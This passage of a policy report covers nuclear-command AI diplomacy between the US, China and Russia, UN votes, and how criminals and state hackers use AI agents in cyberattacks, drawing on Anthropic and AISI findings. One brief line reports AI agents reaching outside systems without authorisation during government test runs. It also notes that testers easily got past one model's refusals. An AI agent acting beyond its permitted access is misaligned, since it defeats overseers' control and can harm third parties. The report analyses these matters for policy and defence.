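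The governments may have opened the channel after 19 November without announcing it, but the accounts of the summit don't suggest they did. Until it opens, an American official who wanted to warn Beijing about an errant AI agent would have to find a senior Chinese official who was awake and willing to take the call. That may be enough when relations are good. A permanent channel might work better in a crisis, depending on who answers it and what they are allowed to say.

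The table lists each step with the kind of evidence behind it.

| Date | Words used | Source | Status | Nuclear or cyber content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Official talks on AI | Both governments' accounts | One round, in Geneva | None |
| 14 May 2024 | "Constructive" exchange | Separate readouts | No second round under Biden | None agreed |
| July 2024 | China suspends arms control talks | Chinese announcement | Trump called for three-way talks with Russia in September 2026 | Nuclear, but not about AI |
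| 16 November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both governments' accounts | Neither side has withdrawn it; no known steps to carry it out | Nuclear |
| May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent's announcement | No known text | Misuse by non-state groups |
| 20 September 2026 | Incident notifications; errant agents, cyber and biological threats as later topics | Xinhua on the talks; Bessent's remarks on the topics | Notifications led to the incident channel | Cyber, in Bessent's remarks only |
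| 25–26 September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits"; a channel for AI incidents | Matching lists from the White House and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Separate November session unconfirmed; channel not operational on 16 November | Neither named |
| 10 November 2026 | Best practices for testing models; human judgment "firmly in command" | Bessent's speech, in ChinaTechNews.com | American expectation | Neither named |
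| 19 November 2026 | "Ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Xi's words, in Xinhua | Xi's proposal, not a joint commitment | Neither named |
| 19 November 2026 | "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" | Joint declaration with Russia, in A News | Reaffirmed by all three leaders | Nuclear; the quoted sentence does not mention AI |
| 20 November 2026 | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Bessent's remark, in The Straits Times | In no written statement | Nuclear by implication |

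## What have multilateral talks on AI and nuclear weapons produced?

There is no binding international rule on AI and nuclear weapons. A year after Biden and Xi promised in Lima to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, the UN General Assembly quoted their words in a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The United States voted against it and China abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although several had already made very similar promises.

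### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference of 2026

The NPT's members hold a review conference every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The 2026 conference ended in May without one, even though, as Perry World House notes, the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Even a sensible new commitment on AI would have had little chance there, so the failure to agree is poor evidence of what governments think about AI in nuclear command.

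At this conference, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop, but only in a national report, which needed no other country's consent.

The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so a few countries can't block a text there, even if they are the ones it is meant to influence. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons that refers to the failure in May. According to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), 150 countries voted for it, seven voted against and 25 abstained. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. The resolution was not about AI, but the Assembly's vote on AI in nuclear command had a similar result.

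### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico proposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states did four things:

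- They demanded that people keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
- They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. These states should also report voluntarily on how they carry out the policies, as far as national security allows.
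- They called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
- They put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, in 2026.

The Assembly's demand goes much further than the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The demand covers the whole command system, so it also applies to early-warning software and programs that advise a president.

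The resolution is also vague because it doesn't define "control" or "oversight". Governments could take its demand to mean either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. A program that recommends a strike to a president arguably doesn't "initiate" the decision. Under the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. On that reading, the Assembly didn't ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything, although its general demand for human control has no such limit.

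In the preamble, the Assembly listed dangers including distorted information, shorter response times, malfunctions and intrusions. It then took note of the Lima statement and urged other countries to make similar declarations.

It also quoted a French and British policy of keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States had made a very similar promise with both countries in 2022, but the Assembly did not mention the US, possibly because the Trump administration did not renew the promise until the following May.

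### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Earlier UN votes on AI in weapons had gone differently. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining.

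| Resolution | Vote | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons, First Committee, 2023 | 164–5–8 | India, Russia |
| Military AI in general, First Committee, 2024 | 165–2–6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI in general, First Committee, 2025 | 166–5–5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, General Assembly, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

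The mild general resolution of 2024 encourages countries to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and asks for a report on their views, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for the resolution under Biden but voted against a similar text a year later under Trump, arguing that the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI.

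That explanation applied to the general resolution. The United States, Britain and France said they could not support the nuclear resolution because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, according to a January 2026 commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

The complaint is accurate. The only benefit the Assembly mentioned is that AI could support nuclear disarmament, for instance by helping to verify it. It did not mention better early warning or fewer false alarms. But the missing paragraph was probably not the only problem, because the three countries could have abstained over it, and Britain and France instead voted against a text that quotes their own policy.

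The scope of the demand may have been a more serious obstacle, although RSIS does not list it among the reasons. Britain and France promise human control over "actions critical to" a nuclear decision, which leaves them free to automate tasks they consider less important. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems themselves. Much of early warning is already automated, so read strictly, the demand might rule out software that has been in use for decades.

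China's reasons are less clear. RSIS says only that they resembled those of the other nuclear-weapon states, not whether they were closer to those of the United States or Russia. By abstaining, China neither opposed a principle it had accepted in Lima nor accepted the wider demand.

Pakistan also abstained. It argued that the text was too narrow because AI creates nuclear risks outside command systems too. It also objected that the text ignored how much nuclear-armed states differ in the way they run their command systems and in what they disclose about them.

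India has since moved closer to the majority's position. On 19 October 2026 its delegate, Manish Tewari, told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that people should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the Lima sentence, his statement covers only that decision, not the whole command system. The subject was on the committee's agenda, but that doesn't oblige anyone to propose a resolution, and it is unclear whether the committee voted on a new version that autumn.

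### Russia's objections

Only Russia opposed all four texts in the table. RSIS reports that Russia called the nuclear resolution premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed the subject among themselves. It objected similarly in 2023, saying the resolution on autonomous weapons would undermine an existing expert group under a treaty on conventional weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

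This position has some merit. Governments that run warning systems know better than others what human control would require of them, and a country without nuclear weapons can demand such control without giving anything up. But a nuclear war would also harm countries without nuclear weapons, and under Russia's approach they would have no say until the nuclear-weapon states had finished talking. Russia also did not propose a date for those talks to start.

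Russia is open to General Assembly resolutions on AI and has proposed one of its own, which explicitly excludes military uses. The Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, adopted it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, as CNews, a Russian technology news site, reports in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The resolution calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

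In its reported objections, Russia disputes who should discuss human control of nuclear weapons and where, but does not argue that a machine should be allowed to launch them. It is therefore hard to know whether Russia would agree to human control in a setting it liked better, or whether it is using procedure to avoid the question.

### What Trump, Xi and Putin discussed

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the leaders of the United States, China and Russia. They talked for about an hour and a half and discussed nuclear weapons and, by Putin's account, the dangers of AI. There is no reliable evidence that they discussed AI in nuclear decisions.

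Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the three leaders' declaration, which does not mention AI. Its four short points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

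The evidence that AI came up is Putin's description of the meeting. He said everyone had broadly agreed on the need to pay attention to certain uses of AI so that they would not threaten security, according to *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Prime. The headline, which translates as "The leaders of Russia, China and the US agreed on the safe use of AI", overstates his account. He did not name the uses or mention nuclear command.

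Key4biz's *Trump*, an Italian report, says that accounts of the three-way meeting dealt mainly with Ukraine, nuclear weapons, Iran and international security. It says the leaders made their statements on AI in their APEC speeches and in Trump's separate meeting with Xi. This is consistent with Putin's account if AI came up only briefly in the three-way meeting. Russia was not part of the agreement on military AI that Bessent later described.

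The promised dialogue could still cover AI, because "nuclear risks" is broad enough to include it. But the declaration sets no timetable and does not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) points out. Putin said nobody would be forced to carry out the decisions and that the leaders had not agreed to meet regularly, according to Fakti.bg's *Putin Calls Meeting with Trump and Xi Productive and Makes Important Admission*. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi, however, said officials from the three countries would continue to coordinate.

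Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, but the declaration doesn't include it. If software ever produced a false alarm, the mechanism would let the government that received it ask the supposed attacker what was happening.

Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations called the declaration "far from meaningful arms control" but "a reasonable down payment on stability", according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*.

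### Why there is no binding rule

Mennesson and Harjani point out that governments have yet to settle what human control means, what counts as oversight and how to hold anyone accountable for systems that outsiders can't see. This helps explain the lack of a precise rule, but it doesn't explain why governments haven't agreed on a vague one. Vague wording usually makes agreement easier, and Biden and Xi reached their agreement without defining human control.

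Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a binding rule would raise the same questions about command systems that may have worried Chinese officials before Lima. The Assembly tried to allow for this by asking only for voluntary reports, but Pakistan still complained about how the text dealt with disclosure. Secrecy gives states a reason to resist inspections and rules on early-warning software, but hardly explains refusing a promise as simple as the Lima sentence.

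Russia can block any text that needs consensus, but five other nuclear-armed states also voted against the 2025 resolution.

Nuclear disarmament also complicates the talks. China insists that the United States and Russia, with over 5,000 warheads each, make deep cuts before it accepts limits on its own much smaller arsenal. The Assembly also linked AI to disarmament by making its demands "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". But China accepted the Lima sentence without asking for American cuts in exchange, four months after it suspended arms control talks. The dispute over warhead numbers therefore needn't prevent a rule on human control if negotiators keep the two issues separate.

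The best explanation for the votes is that nuclear-armed states don't want countries without nuclear weapons to write rules for them. Russia came close to saying so openly. The United States, Britain, France, China and India have all endorsed some form of human control in their own words, yet none voted for it when Mexico proposed it. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian analysis, also lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the resolution's main limits, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

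This can't be the whole explanation, because nuclear-armed states could make a binding rule among themselves. Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS told WFTV that trust between Washington and Beijing is very low and that neither has much incentive to restrict itself if it doubts the other will do the same. She was talking about AI rules in general, but her point applies much more to decision support than to the launch decision. A country that keeps a person in charge of its own missiles loses little even if its rival cheats, at least if its forces can survive a first strike.

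Governments may also want to keep their options open while the technology is new. Perry World House considers this obstacle real but often overstated. It argues that armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it, so an agreement made now would still be relevant for years. It adds that much military AI comes from commercial technology, so some standards and testing practices are already public. Negotiators could refer to those without asking anyone to describe a secret programme.

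### Two countries first, or all nine?

If a rule is easier for two governments to agree on than for all nine nuclear-armed states, the United States and China are an obvious place to start. Perry World House has started a project to look for measures that Beijing and Washington might accept, while taking the views of other nuclear powers into account. A bilateral text can also have influence beyond the two countries, as the Lima statement did when the General Assembly held it up as an example for others.

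A US-China rule on human control of nuclear decisions would not cover the other seven nuclear-armed states. Russia alone has nearly as many warheads as the United States and China combined. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 both concerned a supposed American attack, and a US-China rule would not affect how Russia handled the next one. The rule also would not have applied in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for several days and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan.

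A bilateral promise is also easy to neglect. Washington and Beijing left the Lima sentence out of their September 2026 lists, and other governments had no standing to insist on it. A UN resolution is no more binding, but its supporters can reintroduce it each year and make the nuclear-armed states explain their votes.

On balance, it makes sense for the United States and China to go first, as long as they choose words that others can adopt. Waiting for all nine nuclear-armed states would let Russia or North Korea block a promise that requires very little of the others. The group could also grow quickly, because Britain, France and India have already said people should control nuclear decisions. They could adopt the Lima sentence without changing their declared policies, which would leave four countries outside instead of seven.

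Getting Russia to join would be harder. The natural place to ask is the dialogue on nuclear risks that Putin promised in Shenzhen, because all its members are nuclear-weapon states, though Britain and France are not part of it. If Russia rejected the same sentence there, it could no longer plausibly claim that it objected only to the forum.

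## How much does AI help non-state groups carry out cyberattacks?

The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos prompted the American plan of May 2026 to keep powerful models from non-state groups. Criminals were already using AI by then, mostly older and weaker models. It saves them a lot of time and labour in familiar kinds of attack, and somewhat reduces the skill they need. There is much less evidence that it lets them do anything a skilled hacker couldn't do before.

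### Where AI saves work

Anthropic bans customers it catches using its Claude models for crime, and it publishes some of the cases. A typical data theft has about five stages, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describe criminals using AI in all of them.

| Stage | What AI saves | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weak targets | Labour: agents search huge numbers of systems, day and night | Decide whom to attack |
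| Getting in | Time: agents quickly test stolen passwords and known flaws | Sometimes trick employees over the phone |
| Moving through the network | Skill: agents work out how an unfamiliar system is arranged | Very little in the most automated cases |
| Taking and sorting data | Labour: agents copy and organise more than one person could read | Review the results |
| Getting paid | Some labour: models estimate what a victim can afford and draft the demand | Negotiate, collect and launder the money |

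Attackers used to need the most skill after breaking into a network, because every organisation's network is different and they had to work out where the valuable data were. Anthropic found that attackers now often give an AI agent a general goal and leave the details to it, without fully understanding the network themselves. One intruder went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

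### Criminals and a hacktivist

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a campaign that may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude Code searched for weak systems, assisted during the break-ins and sorted the stolen records. It also analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

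The best-documented criminal cases of 2026 involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied login tokens for more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

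A Russian-speaking extortionist took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for the data. The same extortionist later attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days to try to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

Anthropic also describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, breaking into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement by name. The campaign ran for a month using stolen API keys, which are codes that give a customer's software access to a model and charge the use to the customer's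 account.

These accounts all come from Anthropic, which says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. Nobody has measured how much these attackers would have achieved without AI. ShinyHunters may have achieved quite a lot without it, since the group had already carried out several very large thefts. The hacktivist case is stronger evidence that AI helps, because one person did what would once have taken a team.

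Government evidence comes mainly from the spread of ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a network with its owner's permission. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and uses other companies' models to run a group of agents. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an alert that the FBI issued about ARTEX on 13 November 2026. Attackers had used the program since at least August, and some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

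According to the alert, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations after compromising a cloud backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that these were attempts, not confirmed breaches. Researchers also found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but did not establish how many belonged to criminals.

A platform called CyberStrikeAI, which used 44 AI agents, checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses in October, at least 16 of them in Japan, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. These checks alone don't show that the platform broke into any of the organisations.

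### Espionage by states

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. AI agents did about 80–90% of the work. The campaign is evidence of what a state's hackers can do with AI, though it is often cited alongside the criminal cases. A state's hackers have money, training and protection from arrest that a gang lacks.

It is still relevant to non-state groups because its methods spread. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same methods among every type of attacker it investigated. Free programs had made them easier to adopt by reproducing much of the software that coordinates the agents. Anthropic's investigators now say that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it.

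One group in the 2026 report is hard to classify as state or non-state. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates studying computing. They targeted about fifty organisations, probed foreign government networks and collected material that matched the interests of state intelligence. Anthropic calls this espionage but doesn't say that a government directed it. Anthropic also says the group did its hands-on work only against victims inside China. That would be odd for hackers working for the Chinese government, and it would give the government its own reason to want them caught.

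### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Criminal cases can't show what the strongest models are capable of, because attackers may not have access to them or may use them badly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models' abilities directly. It built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

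In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the multi-step test. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test one skill at a time. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

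A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This is weak evidence that the newer version is better than GPT-5.5, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance in about one comparison in four. The results on AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of progress. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had got stuck before reaching the network's industrial equipment.

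A 30% success rate could be quite good for a criminal, even though it would be poor for an employee. If each attempt were independent, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. In practice, though, a failed attempt might alert the victim before the attacker tries again.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

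It is hard to say how much better, because the test has too few difficult tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

AI agents also reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026, including in the Hugging Face break-in. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports 19 such actions across 10 of 122 AISI test runs in July.

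### How long limits on access last

The developer of a closed model controls who can use it. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, although criminals used its weaker models. Controlling access matters much less once an equally capable open-weight model is available, especially since users can remove its safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The gap depends on the test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude models from four months earlier on short tasks, but on the simulated networks it only matched one from seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks and did considerably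 worse on the 32-step attack.

Safeguards barely affected AISI's tests of these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals with little effort. Cost wasn't much of an obstacle either. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. (The cheapest model also got less far, so these are prices for an attempt, not for a success.)

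If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would have been due between August and November. AISI warns against assuming this, because open-weight developers may not be able to repeat such a large jump. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3. British and American government testers found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly weaker than the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme in Washington. This result fits the estimated lag, because Kimi K3 came only three months after Mythos Preview.

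Limiting access to a closed model for even a few months can be very useful if defenders get the model first and use it to find and repair flaws in widely used software. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that such limits are already pointless. A few months are less useful to a hospital that takes a year to update its computers, and access limits can't protect it permanently.

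Criminals also don't need the best model. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* says the FBI found that Chinese models were the most widely used on attacker-controlled ARTEX systems. DeepSeek's Flash models were used most because they were capable and cheap and had no visible guardrails against cyberattacks. Denying these attackers access to Mythos would have made little difference.

This partly supports Bessent's complaint in November 2026 that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, but he was wrong to say that all of them do. The August 2025 extortionist and the ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude. Several attackers also stole API keys from Anthropic's customers, so their activity looked like a paying customer's.

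Released attack software is as hard to recall as a released model. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) identifies ARTEX's developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and removed the program from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version remained in circulation.

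### Reasons to doubt the alarm

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the intruder, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

Alarms matter because the current tools are easy to detect. Google's security researchers say the tools "trade stealth for velocity", according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). An organisation that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing an agent that tries every possible way in. But many organisations don't monitor their networks well, so a test without defenders is fairly realistic for them.

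Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency also said the AI tools did not give them capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

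Anthropic's account, like the previous one, describes familiar attacks that have become faster and cheaper. Anthropic says that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique, although the French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw. The two accounts differ mainly on how much skill an attacker still needs. Anthropic seems to take the more alarming view, writing that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. Neither account compares novices with and without AI.

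AI appears to be starting to do more than speed up old methods. In November 2026, Google reported its first case of attackers using AI to find and exploit software flaws without human involvement, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The system examined software updates to see what they repaired, so it was mostly a very fast way to attack people who had not yet installed those updates.

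News of attacks can also make the problem look bigger than it is. The FBI published its ARTEX alert during a run of American outages that affected Microsoft 365 and several large banks and halted air traffic nationwide for hours. Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence linked any of the outages to ARTEX.

### Getting paid

To make money from a break-in, criminals also need servers to work from, places to keep and sell stolen data, and a way to collect payment without getting caught. Each of these can give them away. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran an automated operation on ten rented servers but still exposed the address of one of them and several of the access codes for its messaging channels.

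Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible reward largely unchanged. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of earning a $100,000 ransom, or $5,000 on average. It would lose money if it took $10,000 worth of skilled labour, but become profitable if AI cut the cost to $1,000. Criminals would then have reason to attack small organisations they used to ignore, even though no single attack had become more damaging.

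The number of break-ins could therefore grow faster than the money criminals make from them. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that some hackers are launching so many AI-based attacks that they are too busy to collect ransoms. The victims still lose their data, even if the hackers never follow up.

AI may also begin to ease this bottleneck. India's cyber agency warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business processes to trigger payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). An attacker who can make a company's own systems send money doesn't have to persuade anyone to pay a ransom. But banks and police can sometimes trace where the money goes.

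### Attack against defence

Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several of them to search a test version of their research platform for weaknesses. They found and fixed several real ones, including a fault in their cloud system that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can see their own code and settings, take their time searching for flaws, and fix them permanently. Software companies can also protect millions of customers with one update. An attacker has to find a flaw from outside and use it before defenders fix it.

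But after defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write the repair, check that it doesn't break anything and install it everywhere. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that the NCSC expects AI to cause a surge of urgent updates. Attackers can also study each update to learn what was wrong with the old version, and with AI they can sometimes turn that into a working attack within hours. So defenders who use AI to find more flaws could temporarily increase the risk to organisations that are slow to install updates.

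Incomplete repairs may cause a similar problem. In RAND's tests, one AI model used the progress a different model had made in an earlier attack, which saved time and money. An organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in may make the next one easier. It would also be harder to tell which intruder did what.

Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. This seems right, because an attacker whose agent fails can try another target, while a defender whose agent wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers has harmed the hospital. In the longer term the balance could move either way, depending largely on whether organisations with little money can get security fixes installed for them.

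Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, also thinks expert human hackers remain better than AI. He told NDTV that attackers still break in the easy way, through flaws that have existed for years, and use AI to scale up once inside.

### Terrorists

The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases were criminals, suspected state hackers and people with political motives, and none was a terrorist group. Reports of the FBI's alert on ARTEX also mention criminals and states. There is solid evidence that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, but these sources contain no evidence that terrorists do.

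This absence is better evidence that no attack has happened than that no group is preparing one. If terrorists had used AI to shut down a power grid, the victims would have noticed and the group would probably have claimed responsibility. But a group practising with an open-weight model on its own computers might leave nothing for a company or the police to find.

Terrorists differ from criminals in ways that could make AI either more or less useful to them. They don't need to collect a ransom, so the difficulty of getting paid wouldn't hold them back. But a group that wants to cause visible destruction has little use for stolen customer records. It would have to interfere with physical equipment, which usually takes specialised knowledge. Mythos Preview's success on "Cooling Tower" suggests that AI could supply some of this knowledge, though the test used a simulated network that nobody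 was defending.

The closest real case is the French-speaking hacktivist, who had a political motive, worked alone and broke into at least 14 organisations. Anthropic doesn't accuse this person of violence, but a violent group could use a searchable database of political opponents to find people to threaten or attack. It could build such a database without attacking a power grid.

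## Can the United States and China cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks by non-state groups?

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015, he and President Barack Obama agreed that their governments would help each other investigate cybercrime and would not steal companies' secrets. The agreement is the closest precedent for what American and Chinese officials began discussing in 2026. Little in it depended on the technology of the time, so either government could have used it to ask for help with an AI-assisted attack.

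The White House, quoted in the law firm Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, said each government would answer the other's requests promptly, collect electronic evidence, "mitigate malicious cyber activity emanating from their territory" and report back on its investigations. These commitments had to be consistent with national law, which left plenty of room to refuse. A high-level dialogue would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

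The promise about companies' secrets mattered more to Obama, who had called alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" about a week before Xi arrived. The two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The ban didn't cover ordinary espionage, in which one government reads another's files. The presidents also agreed to promote norms for how states behave in cyberspace, according to Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*.

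A government can easily tell whether its requests for help get answers, but it is much harder to tell whether theft has stopped. Obama said beside Xi at the White House, "The question now is: Are words followed by action?" (Los Angeles Times, 2015). China was promising to stop thefts it had publicly denied being behind.

If security companies detected fewer Chinese intrusions after such an agreement, that wouldn't have proved the agreement worked. Beijing might have told its hackers to stop, but they might also have become better at hiding or moved from company secrets to government files. Xi might also have had his own reasons to rein in officers who hacked for private profit, in which case the fall would have come without any agreement. By 2026 the two governments were again accusing each other of targeting companies' secrets.

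### The UN convention and the police

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which covers hacking and ransomware attacks, would give a legal basis to the kind of help that Obama and Xi promised. Its members could ask each other to preserve electronic data quickly while a formal request was being processed, and a network of contact points would take urgent requests at any hour, according to *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026), a report in the Dominican newspaper Diario Libre.

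The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. By early November 2026, 95 states had signed it but only three had ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database lists those three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. China signed on the first day, 25 October 2025, as did Russia, Britain, France, Iran and North Korea. The United States did not, and its State Department told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty". The Dutch database still did not list the United States as a signatory in July 2026. States can sign until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime.

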